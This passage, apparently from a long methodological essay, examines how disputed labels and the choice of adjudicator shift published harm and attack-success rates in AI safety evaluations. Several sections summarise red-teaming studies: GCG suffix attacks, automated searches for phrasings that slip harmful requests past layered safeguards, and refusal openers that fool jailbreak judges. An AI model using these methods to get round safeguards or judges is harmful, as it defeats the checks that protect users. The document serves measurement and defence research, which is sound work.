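| 0.80, 0.98 | 20% | 14.2% | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| 0.80, 0.98 | 2% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
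| 0.98, 0.80 | 20% | 30.4% | 28.3% | 23.2% |
| 0.98, 0.80 | 2% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 5.9% |

When the raters make both kinds of error at similar rates, dropping disputed responses gives a harm rate closer to the truth than having a peer adjudicate them. Peer adjudication is closer in both rows where the raters mainly miss harm. If they mainly raise false alarms, the better method depends on the true harm rate. At 2%, nearly all the disputed responses are safe, and a peer who raises false alarms as often as the original raters labels many of them harmful.

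An error-free third rater gives the most accurate rate in all six rows. Such a rater can only correct labels, but those corrections can still move the published rate away from the truth if two kinds of error had been cancelling each other out. This happens in the version of Case 3 with 20 harmful borderline responses.

To apply these conditions, an evaluator needs to know which way the raters err, but their labels are only partial evidence of this. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two raters labelled the same pairs of prompts and responses. One marked 161 pairs harmful and the other 103. The reported agreement and kappa are consistent with a sample of 1,050 pairs and 78 disagreements, 68 marked harmful only by the first rater and 10 only by the second. The raters clearly apply different thresholds, but an evaluator can't tell from these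 counts whether the first raises false alarms or the second misses harm.

A similar ambiguity appears when people review labels that someone else supplied. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, respondents who checked such labels endorsed 91.0% of the harmful ones but only 65.3% of the benign ones, partly because some thought that fictional or softened scenarios kept their harmful intent. The paper attributes the disputes to both faulty samples and different readings of the labelling guide, and says the disputed items still need adjudication.

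A trustworthy adjudicator can supply the missing evidence by settling a random sample of the disputes. The truly harmful share of disputes is 20% in Case 1 and 67% in Case 2, so even a modest sample would distinguish the two cases. Dropping the disputes matters more the further that share is from the agreed-only rate. A peer's decisions are less reliable, because a peer in Case 1 calls 26% of the disputes harmful when only 20% are. Either kind of adjudicator would also need to check agreed responses to find mistakes that the first two raters share.

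### Why two raters cannot reveal their own error rates

The labels alone don't give an evaluator enough information to estimate sensitivity and specificity and then correct the harm rate. In Case 1, both raters call 170 of 1,000 responses harmful, each calls another 90 harmful that the other calls safe, and both call 650 safe. All three combinations below produce exactly those counts.

| True harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
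|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 20.0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 39.8% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

More labels from the same two raters would not help to choose between them. Two of the three true rates also lie outside the worst-case bounds for adjudication (17% to 35%), because those bounds are calculated as if every agreed label were correct.

Walter and Irwig explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. Two raters can produce four combinations of labels, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data provide three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the true rate). With three raters, the eight possible combinations provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. With four, there are fifteen numbers and nine unknowns, which leaves six numbers to test whether the model fits.

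Two raters are enough if the evaluator adds assumptions. Assuming that sensitivity equals specificity gives the correct 20% in Case 1, but it gives 14.0% in Case 2, where the assumption is false. The evaluator could instead have the same two raters label two groups of responses with different harm rates. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. The groups could be responses from two models, but the error rates will differ if one model writes vaguer answers that are harder to judge.

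### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the true labels. They applied the method to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. It works by repeated approximation:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
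2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the overall rate and each rater's error rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is truly positive, given its labels.
4. Recalculate the rates with these probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat until they stop changing.

Walter and Irwig report data from three radiologists who independently examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. At least two of them reported thickening in 76 men, or 4.5%. If the majority was right about every man, reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 cases (14.5%), reader 2 missed 19 (25.0%) and reader 3 missed 12 (15.8%). On the same assumption, their false-alarm rates on the other 1,616 men were 1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3%.

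For 12 men, readers 1 and 2 reported thickening and reader 3 did not. The chance that a man has thickening and receives these three labels is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.75 × 0.158, or about 0.0046. The chance that he has none and receives them is 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.037 × 0.987, or about 0.0005. The probability that a man with these labels has thickening is therefore 0.0046 / 0.0051, or about 0.90, so the next round counts the 12 men as roughly 10.8 cases. The table gives these probabilities after one round and at Walter and Irwig's final estimates.

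| Who reported thickening | Men | Majority | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | No | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | No | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | No | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Nobody | 1,513 | No | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

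The final estimate is about 92 cases, or 5.4%, compared with 76 by majority vote. Most of the increase comes from the 103 men in whom only one reader reported thickening, about 15 of whom are true cases according to the model. The model also estimates that the readers miss between 24% and 36% of cases, more than the majority labels suggested. When two readers miss the same case, a majority vote labels it negative and counts the third reader's correct report as a false alarm.

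The corrected rate of 5.4% is uncertain. Walter and Irwig give it a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 1% to 10% and easily includes the majority's 4.5%. Safety evaluations that label a few hundred responses per model would usually have even less information about rare harms.

Peer adjudication does not collect enough labels for this method if each rater may have different error rates. When a third rater sees only the disputes, there are six possible outcomes, which give five independent numbers for estimating the same seven unknowns. Having the third rater label the agreed responses too can't change any majority, but it gives the method enough data to estimate how often a majority is wrong.

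### How far to trust the estimates

The calculation has a second solution, in which positive and negative are swapped. The radiologists' labels would be equally likely if about 95% of the men had thickening and they nearly always reported the opposite of the truth. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) excludes such solutions by requiring every rater's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, meaning the rater does better than guessing. That seems a safe assumption for anyone who has read the guidelines.

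Independence is much harder to defend. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it the method's key assumption, and adds that the model has proved useful despite simplifying reality. Borderline responses violate the assumption, because a response that confuses one rater is likely to confuse the next. If three raters label the responses in Case 3, the method estimates a harm rate of 10.3%. This is close to the true 10.5% only by luck, because the estimate would still be 10.3% if none of the borderline responses were harmful and the true rate were 4.5%.

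In a master's thesis on models of this kind, Torrance (1994) found that dependent errors usually make the estimated rate too high when the true rate is below 50%. She considered the methods most dangerous when the true rate is low and false alarms are common. Both conditions would hold if raters who flag too readily labelled the outputs of a model that is rarely harmful.

The problem in Case 3 is undetectable with three raters, because the model reproduces their labels exactly. With four raters, the model would predict about 47 unanimous harmful verdicts per 1,000 responses, but the true process produces 51. Han and colleagues ran this kind of check on two real datasets: dental X-rays that five dentists had examined for decay, and sentence pairs that online workers had labelled. They generated artificial labels from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones. The Dawid–Skene model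 failed, and the only models that passed let items vary in difficulty and gave each rater a separate sensitivity and specificity.

Even a good fit does not establish the harm rate. The votes on Qwen3-8B's HarmEval responses in *ForeSight* fit a simple model in which 20% of the responses are harmful, each judge recognises a harmful response 44% of the time, and no judge labels a safe response harmful. The model predicts 458, 46, 36 and 9 responses with zero, one, two and three harmful votes, and the actual counts are 458, 46, 37 and 9. But the same equations also describe a model in which 20% of the responses are borderline and each judge calls a borderline response harmful 44% of the time, whether or not it is harmful. The true harm rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

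The FDA has faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, where different models can fit the data equally well but give very different error rates. It recommends reporting results from several models and sets of assumptions. An evaluator could narrow the range here by having a relevant expert read a sample of the 83 HarmEval responses on which the judges disagreed.

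## How far have resolved disputes moved published results?

*DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of the harms that language models cause disabled people, reports harm rates with and without the disputed responses. Two human annotators from a group of four labelled each of 525 responses from three models. They agreed on 382 responses and called 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth rater settled the other 143, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the harm rate to 23.6% across all 525.

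| Treatment of the 143 disputes | Harmful (arithmetic) | Total | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 67 | 525 | 12.8% (arithmetic) |
| Drop | 67 | 382 | 17.5% |
| Send to the fifth rater | 124 | 525 | 23.6% |
| Count as harmful | 210 | 525 | 40.0% (arithmetic) |

Adjudication raised the harm rate by about a third (arithmetic), even though the fifth rater called most of the disputed responses safe. The rate rose because the fifth rater called 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful, and that share, 39.9% (arithmetic), was well above the agreed-only rate. If the fifth rater had called only 25 of them harmful, the rate would have stayed the same (arithmetic).

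Sampling error on 525 responses works out to about 3.6 points either way, so a six-point shift is not small. It is nearly as large as the 6.9-point gap between the adjudicated rates for Grok (22.9%) and Phi (16.0%). Llama's adjudicated rate is 32.0%.

Agreement between the annotators was low, with kappa averaging 0.31 and ranging from 0.10 to 0.72. They disagreed most often about denial of human rights and harmful advice related to identity, disputing a third of the responses in each category. When they rated the prompts, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. If they judged the responses the same way, whether a response was disputed depended partly on which two people labelled it.

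### Two other sets of human labels

Resolving every dispute as harmful can leave the measured harm rate unchanged. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that many innocuous additions to a harmful response, such as an opening sentence of refusal, could make an automated judge call it safe. To check that the altered responses were still harmful, two annotators independently labelled 80 that a judge had wrongly called safe. They agreed that 75 were harmful and disagreed on five. Gao adjudicated those five as harmful, so the rate was 100% both among the agreed responses and in the final count of 80.

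The 75 agreed responses must also all have been harmful, so the harm rate is 100% whether the disputed responses are left out or included as adjudicated (arithmetic). Counting the disputed responses as safe would have given 93.8% (arithmetic).

Unusually, there was good reason to expect these responses to be harmful before anyone labelled them, because an earlier human majority had called the originals harmful and the additions left the harmful text intact. The adjudicated rate is therefore probably right. In two of the five disputes, the opening refusal had misled the dissenting annotator. But because Gao sampled only responses that should have been harmful, the result doesn't show how disputes would resolve in an ordinary evaluation.

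An older dataset has a more typical mixture. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) reports three labels for each of 1,000 responses from ten models. Five of the researchers did the labelling, choosing between safe, unsafe and uncertain. All three labels matched on 726 responses, two matched on 247, and all three differed on 27. Of the 247 two-to-one splits, 87 had two safe labels and one unsafe, 64 had two unsafe and one safe, and the remaining 96, by subtraction, included an uncertain label.

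A majority vote would call 42% of the 151 safe–unsafe splits unsafe (arithmetic). The published totals for each rater imply that 28% to 37% of the responses unanimously labelled safe or unsafe were unsafe (arithmetic). Adding the splits to these would raise the unsafe rate by roughly 1 to 2.5 points (arithmetic), even though most of the splits resolve as safe, as in *DisaBench*. The researchers collected these labels to check an automated judge, not to publish a human harm rate.

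### Disputes among automated evaluators

Automated evaluators disagree with each other too, and a person can settle those disagreements. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the 1,040 responses that the paper's first author labelled. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four used GPT-4o as a judge, each with a different prompt. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B produced the responses under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

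All eight evaluators rejected 918 responses and accepted 10 as successful attacks. They split on the remaining 112. The author labelled every response without seeing the evaluators' verdicts.

| Responses | Number | Successes, by the author's labels | Success rate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight evaluators agreed | 928 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Evaluators split | 112 | 39 | 34.8% |
| All | 1,040 | 48 | 4.6% |

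An evaluator who kept only the unanimous verdicts would report 10 successes in 928 responses, or 1.1%. Using the author's labels to settle the split verdicts would give 49 in 1,040, or 4.7%, more than four times as high (both calculated). The split verdicts made up about a tenth of the responses but held four-fifths of the successes (calculated).

The unanimous verdicts were mostly correct by the author's standard. Llama Guard 3, one of the eight evaluators, missed only three of the 48 successes, so at most three can be among the 918 responses that all eight rejected. By calculation, at least six of the 10 responses that all eight accepted were successes. The agreed-only rate is low because it leaves out most of the successes, not because the evaluators agreed on wrong answers.

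Unanimity among eight evaluators is a much stricter requirement than agreement between two, so two raters would probably dispute fewer responses, and the gap between the rates would probably be smaller.

Some disagreements reflect different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 once produced an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody. The author's guideline does not count obvious jokes as successes.

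Disagreements of this kind affected the comparison between the two models. The HarmBench classifier put attack success at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, largely because it missed 14 Llama-3 successes on misinformation requests. OpenAI's classifier put it at 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, because it flagged many of Llama-3's refusals to help with bombs or weapons. Only the difference under OpenAI's classifier was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The author's labels showed no clear difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

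### Responses that a grader refused to judge

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) study whether putting several safeguards around a language model helps. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail on different inputs, because adding more achieves little if they all let through the same attacks.

The researchers tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training:

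- two filters that look for unnatural text
- two probes that read the model's activations
- a guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that changes some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the results

For each safeguard, an automated search looked for phrasings that would get each of 100 harmful requests through. Three independent runs gave 300 attempts per safeguard and 300 more on the model with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, but the attack succeeded there too rarely to settle their main question.

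An automated grader judged each distinct response five times, and the majority decided the label. The grader was a safety-trained model, and it refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. These abstentions leave the evaluator with the same choice as disputed pairs do, although they involve no conflicting labels. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all 240 to a second grader from a different developer, which labelled 167 of them harmful.

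The table shows how each choice affects the attack success rate under the search-based attack.

| Safeguard | Abstentions in 300 attempts | Count as safe | Drop (approximate arithmetic) | Second grader | Count as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Refusal prompt | 29 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Aggregator | 25 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Guard model | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

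Dropping the abstentions gives almost the same rates as resolving them. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded in about 73% of the attempts that the first grader judged. The rounded rates imply that the second grader called between 23 and 26 of the 28 abstentions harmful, or 82% to 93%. Including the abstentions adds only one or two points, because those percentages are not far above 73% and the abstentions make up only 9% of the attempts.

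The same abstentions would raise the measured harm rate much more for a safer model. If the first grader had found only 5% of the other responses harmful, resolving the 28 abstentions the same way would have added seven or eight percentage points.

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that counting abstentions as safe would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard that had abstentions. An evaluator could easily make this mistake, for example by using a script that treats anything other than a clear "harmful" verdict as safe. The responses on which the grader abstained were not refusals by the target model, and they were about as long as the ones it judged.

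### A person relabels the difficult responses

Alotaibi and Ahmed base their main conclusion on φ, the correlation between the outcomes of attacks on two safeguards. φ is 1 if both safeguards let through exactly the same requests and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so even two runs of the attack with no safeguard tend to succeed on the same ones. The average φ between such runs was 0.620. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher φ, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the failures of any two safeguards are more strongly correlated than the successes of repeated attacks on the unprotected model.

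Counting every abstention as safe would not have changed the conclusion. It would have raised the baseline to 0.685 and left two pairs above it, by at most 0.021.

The researchers also compared the automated grader's labels with those of one researcher, who labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which safeguard was in place. Most of these responses were difficult for the grader.

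| Reason for selection | Responses | Human label matched the automated label |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's five judgements were split | 341 | 192 (56%) |
| The grader abstained and the second grader decided | 197 | 151 (77%) |
| Random sample of unanimous judgements | 80 | 63 (79%) |

On the split responses, the human's labels matched the grader's majority no more often than chance. The human also labelled more responses harmful overall, 494 compared with the grader's 402.

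Alotaibi and Ahmed then recalculated their results with the human labels, which were available for 584 of the 2,400 attempts. Using them changed 153 labels from safe to harmful and 60 from harmful to safe. These counts imply that more than a third of the 584 labels changed, but that the overall attack success rate rose by only 3.9 points because the changes partly cancelled out. The rise for each safeguard was between 0.00 and 0.06. The baseline φ fell to 0.594, and no pair of safeguards was above it, so the main conclusion held.

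Some of the study's other comparisons are more sensitive to relabelling. The aggregator cut attack success only from 0.74 to 0.65, so a change of up to 0.06 in either rate could substantially affect that comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that label noise matters for the finer comparisons. The guard model cut attack success from 0.74 to 0.03, a difference too large for relabelling to plausibly explain.

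A full relabelling might also have moved the rates further. The other 1,816 attempts kept their automated labels, and the human labeller had disagreed with 17 of the 80 unanimous ones in the sample. The human labels weren't perfectly stable either, since 9 of 124 changed when the same person relabelled those responses later.

### When the result is a difference between two conditions

In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) study whether models respond less safely to a harmful request when it contains more concrete detail. Because a model might fail to recognise the purpose of a vague request, they test understanding separately from safety.

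Their benchmark, RiskCueBench, has 120 harmful intentions and 40 control intentions. Each intention appears in four prompts, abstract or specific, with or without an explicit sign of risk. None of the prompts asks for working instructions. The researchers gave all 640 prompts to 25 models twice, once asking the model to identify the request's purpose and once asking it to respond as an assistant. This produced 32,000 outputs.

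The main comparison is between abstract and specific prompts without an explicit sign of risk, using the 2,335 pairs in which the model identified the purpose both times. Responses to the specific prompts scored 0.440 lower on a safety scale from 0 to 4. The refusal rate was 17.5 percentage points lower, and the rate of unsafe cooperation was 10.7 percentage points higher.

Three language models labelled each output. An AI adjudicator decided the label if the models disagreed about refusal or unsafe cooperation, or if their safety scores were at least two points apart. Smaller disagreements were settled by majority vote or, for numerical scores, by the median. The adjudicator saw the three earlier labels and the experimental condition, so it was not blind.

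The adjudicator handled 6,438 items, or 20.1% of all outputs. But the labels that triggered adjudication apply only to the 16,000 assistant responses, so the share of those in dispute is probably closer to 40% (our calculation). The published agreement rates support this, because they imply that the three models disagreed about unsafe cooperation alone in 34% of the assistant responses (our calculation).

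Wang and colleagues recalculated the change in safety score in several ways.

| Labels or responses used | Change in safety score |
|---|---|
| Final labels | −0.440 |
| Majority or median labels | −0.503 |
| Adjudicated responses excluded | −0.481 |
| Adjudicated responses only | −0.385 |

More specific prompts led to lower safety scores in every version. The largest and smallest estimates differ by 0.118, about a quarter of the main result (our calculation). That difference is small compared with the main result's 95% interval, which runs from −0.913 to −0.120.

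Wang and colleagues describe these checks as covering different subsets, so the figure of −0.503 may apply only to responses whose labels came from a vote. In that case, it does not compare voting with adjudication on the same data. If it instead covers the same pairs as the main result, with votes in place of the adjudicator's decisions, then adjudication made the effect about an eighth smaller, calculated from the two figures. This would mean the adjudicator saw less difference between abstract and specific prompts in the disputed responses than the majority did.

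The four estimates also share a weakness because they all rely on labels from language models. In a separate check, two people labelled 400 outputs, chosen to include many borderline cases, and a third person settled their disagreements. The benchmark's final labels matched the human ones on 76.5% of the judgements about unsafe cooperation but only 40.4% of the safety scores. Wang and colleagues do not recalculate the effect with the human labels. The effect has the same direction across the different ways of combining the models' labels, but a bias that the models have in common could still affect all four estimates.

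### The shortage of paired human rates

The next table gives the dispute share and the harmful share of disputes for four of the results. All figures except the dispute share and agreed-only rate for *DisaBench* are calculated from published counts and rates.

| Study | Dispute share | Agreed-only rate | Harmful share of disputes | Change after resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DisaBench* | 27.2% | 17.5% | 39.9% | +6.1 points |
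| Wan and colleagues | 10.8% | 1.1% | 34.8% | +3.6 points |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, no safeguard | 9.3% | about 73% | 82–93% | +1 to 2 points |
| Gao | 6.3% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Resolving the disputes did not lower the rate in any of these cases, but this is weak evidence of a general pattern. Only *DisaBench* compares two rates based on human labels for responses that researchers had not selected for being harmful. The disputes in Wan and colleagues' study were between automated evaluators, and those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study were cases where one grader refused to judge.

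Human studies often publish only one of the two rates, agreed-only or adjudicated. Bosco and Srinivasan had no third rater, so their data give an agreed-only rate and bounds on the adjudicated one. Wang and colleagues had a third person settle disputes, but they report only how well the benchmark's labels matched the final human labels, not how many disputes there were or how they were resolved. Publishing every rater's label would let readers calculate both rates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues released all three labels for each of their 1,000 responses.

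There are too few paired rates to reliably convert an agreed-only rate from one paper into an adjudicated rate. The six-point rise in *DisaBench* would not apply to a model with a different share of disputes, or to raters who disagree for different reasons. Each change in the table also depends on a single adjudicator's decisions. With the same original labels, a different fifth rater could have put the *DisaBench* rate anywhere between 12.8% and 40.0%.

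## Who should the third rater be, and what should they see?

If two adjudicators rule on the same disputes, the difference between their published harm rates equals the difference in the share of disputes they call harmful, multiplied by the share of all responses that are disputed. In *DisaBench*, an adjudicator who called 50% of the disputed responses harmful, instead of 40%, would have raised the harm rate by nearly three percentage points.

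Evaluators can also replace the peer, expert or original raters with an author of the study or another model. Either can correct some errors and add others.

| Who decides | Errors they can correct | Errors they can add |
|---|---|---|
| A peer | One rater's slip or careless reading | Mistakes common among people with the same training |
| A subject expert | Mistakes due to missing technical knowledge | A different standard from the one in the labelling guide |
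| The original raters, by discussion | Overlooked details and misread instructions | Deference to the most persuasive rater |
| An author of the study | Misreadings of the labelling guide | A lean towards the result the study predicts |
| Another model | Random variation in one model's output | Mistakes that models share |

### A peer or a discussion

Koomullil's study of whether grants were for research allows a comparison between a peer's vote and a discussion, although it is not about AI safety. Like harm raters, its three readers sometimes had little information to judge from, because some grant descriptions gave only the name of a field or programme.

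If a peer had cast the third vote, the majority label would have been "research" for 68 of the 152 split texts. After discussion, the readers labelled 107 of them research. The table adds the 499 texts on which the readers agreed from the start, and its figures are derived from the published counts.

| Treatment of the 152 split texts | Labelled research | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 74 | 499 | 14.8% |
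| Majority of the three first labels | 142 | 651 | 21.8% |
| Discussion | 181 | 651 | 27.8% |

Choosing discussion over a vote moved the share by six points, almost as much as choosing a vote over dropping the texts.

The discussion favoured the label "research". The group chose it on 61 of the 68 texts where two readers had first chosen it, and on 46 of the 84 where only one had. The third reader had initially labelled the most texts as research, and the final decisions matched that reader's first labels on 109 of the 152 texts, compared with 85 and 57 for the other two.

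The third reader may have noticed signs of research that the others had overlooked but accepted once they saw them, or may have been more persuasive. The workbook shuffled the first labels on every row to hide whose label was whose, but people who argue a case in person soon reveal their own view. Every final decision was unanimous, which fits either explanation, and the readers recorded no reasons.

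Discussion may also favour the rater who sees harm, because someone who has found a usable instruction halfway down a long response can point to it, while a rater who found none has no similar evidence to offer. Discussion could then correct oversights that a peer would repeat, and it would tend to raise the harm rate. But a confident rater could also persuade the others that an innocent passage is harmful. If each rater wrote down their reasons before the discussion, an evaluator could check whether it had corrected an oversight or introduced an error.

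The choice of labels changed Koomullil's estimate of how much money went to research. The first reader's labels alone gave $11.29 billion, with a sampling interval of $10.3 to $12.2 billion. The adjudicated labels gave $13.49 billion, which is $2.20 billion more and outside that interval. This increase combines the effects of adding two readers and of the discussion. On the split texts alone, the discussion assigned 67% of the money to research, while a majority vote would have assigned 47%.

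### Subject experts

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had two kinds of adjudicator review the same 834 passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions. The adjudicators decided whether each passage contained a factual error, not whether it could cause harm. The original annotators had disagreed about 402 of the passages. In another 389, only GPT-5, acting as an automated judge, had reported an error.

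The medical experts were general practitioners who relied mainly on their training, while the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. Some passages went to two adjudicators of the same kind, and comparing their decisions shows how much the result depends on the individual.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passages judged to contain an error | 84% | 75% |
| First judgements that more research was needed | 12% | 35% |
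| Passages with two adjudicators | 114 | 203 |
| Agreement between the two | 81% | 67% |
| Agreement expected by chance (arithmetic) | 80% | 62% |

The experts' 81% agreement is close to what chance would produce. Both experts reported an error in 90 of the 114 passages, and two people who each report errors in 89% of passages would agree about 80% of the time by chance. The fact-checkers agreed less often but were slightly further above chance. Neither result suggests that a second adjudicator of the same kind would reproduce the first one's decisions on individual passages.

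Experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of passages. When they disagreed, the expert saw an error about twice as often as the fact-checker did. Replacing one group with the other would therefore change the error rate among disputed passages by about nine points, even though both groups are well qualified for the task.

Some of the errors the adjudicators added came from a wider definition of error. The original annotators' guide did not ask them to verify references, but the medical experts' instructions said a wrong or nonexistent publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. The original labels also did not cover missing information. Both kinds of adjudicator found errors in passages where the earlier comments concerned citations or missing information. An evaluator who compares labels before and after such a review therefore can't attribute the whole change to the experts' better knowledge.

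The medical professionals among the original annotators also reported fewer errors than the students training for medical careers and the AI researchers, and missed more of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed. This is possibly because the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgements. The expert adjudicators had an easier task in one respect, because someone had usually already claimed that a particular passage was wrong.

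Experts sometimes disagree even when they have all the relevant knowledge. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise how urgently a person needs medical care. Panels of five emergency physicians rated cases on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The physicians disagreed substantially on 217 cases. Another emergency physician, who could see the panel's ratings, then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and chose the panel's median label in only six. These 20 were unusually difficult, because the researchers had picked cases where a model had also changed its answer. On cases like these, the harm rate after expert adjudication would depend heavily on which expert the evaluator hired.

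### An author or a single reviewer

An author knows what the labelling guide is supposed to mean and can apply it consistently, but also knows what result the study predicts and may share assumptions with the method under test.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a physician who was also an author checked automated judges of clinical notes. The judges were supposed to notice when a note left out something the patient and doctor had discussed. The paper's own method and a more conventional judge reached opposite conclusions on ten notes. The physician reviewed these without seeing either verdict and agreed with the paper's method on all ten.

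Hiding the verdicts prevented the physician from simply favouring the new method. But the physician still had their own idea of what counts as an omission, which may also have shaped the method. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the physician had designed the instruments under review, and that nobody outside the author group had adjudicated the judges' outputs.

They did get an outside check on their rules for grading severity. An independent clinician graded 12 findings blind, matching the rules on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. When the author and the clinician differed from the rules, they tended to do so in opposite directions, although they graded different material. A one-grade difference reverses the label if the line between safe and harmful falls between those two grades.

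A single reviewer's decisions can also affect results far beyond the items that person reads. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) used incident reports to check a ranking of security risks by OWASP, a software security organisation. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. A reviewer decided the final category for 1,200 of them, and those decisions served as the answer key.

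The reviewer's sample included incidents on which all three models agreed as well as those on which they differed, so the reviewer could find mistakes that the models shared. The researchers combined the reviewer's decisions with 323 other manual checks to estimate how often the models' labels were correct. The estimate was 93% for some categories but only 13% for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (numerical representations of text).

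Lambros and Wilson then used these accuracy estimates to correct the number of incidents in each category. If the reviewer consistently drew the boundary between two categories in the wrong place, the error would carry over into the corrected totals. Some boundaries were hard to draw, since a political deepfake could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI or as an attack that uses images to avoid a safety filter.

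Having the same person label texts twice would help measure random inconsistency. In the grant study, the first reader labelled 150 texts again some weeks later as research, not research or unclear, without seeing the models' or other readers' labels, and gave the same answer on 75%. Relabelling can't reveal a consistent bias, because the reader would probably have it both times.

### Another model

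A model can adjudicate thousands of disputes cheaply, and it can correct a label that another model got wrong by chance. But models learn from similar text and may react to the same misleading features of a response. If the first models label a response as a refusal only because it opens with an apology, the adjudicating model may do the same.

The grant study shows how common shared errors can be. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini differed from the adjudicated human labels on 11%, 14% and 13% of the 651 texts. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.2% of the texts (0.11 × 0.14 × 0.13). All three actually differed from the human label on 25 texts, or 3.8%.

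A third model that settled only disputes between the other two would never receive those 25 texts. Having it check the agreed labels too would help less than an evaluator might hope. Claude and Gemini were both wrong on about 6% of texts, and all three models were wrong on 3.8%, so GPT-5 mini would have repeated roughly two-thirds of the mistakes the other two shared. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have repeated about 13%.

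The third model's vote is also less reliable on disputed texts than its overall accuracy suggests. The three models split on 125 texts, and the published figures imply that the majority was wrong on about a third of them. This error rate is much higher than any single model's rate across all texts, because the models tend to split on difficult texts.

The human labels used to count these errors are uncertain. All three models were wrong together on 59 texts when measured against the first reader's labels alone, but at least one of the other human readers agreed with the models on 47 of those. Koomullil found many more joint errors than would be expected if the models erred independently, whichever set of human labels he used. His figures do not show whether this is because the models were trained similarly or because some texts are hard for everyone. In either case, agreement among three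 models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters.

Automated judges share some weaknesses whatever the prompt. Fox and colleagues compared correct clinical notes with versions containing one planted error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed version a lower score. The rate for eight automated judge designs was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing one, where chance would give 0.5. Neither changing the wording nor taking several votes made the judges usable for detecting omissions. In harm labelling, automated judges could similarly miss responses that are dangerous because they leave out a warning.

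A model can also miss errors in the text. In 173 of Cecil and Freedman's 834 passages, GPT-5 found no error where the medical experts found one, and in 62 it reported an error where they found none. Misses outnumbered false alarms even though the researchers had included 389 of the passages because GPT-5 had flagged them.

Agreement between models and people was about 77% in both RiskCueBench and Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. At that level of agreement, the harm rate in a safety evaluation could change substantially if the errors are mostly in one direction.

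Models may also make an uncertain case look settled. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled repeated answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 217 cases that divided the physicians. In 91.2% of those cases, more than half of the models' answers gave the same urgency level. On average, the models recommended more urgent care than the physicians had. An evaluator who saw only the models' labels would have little reason to suspect that experts disagreed.

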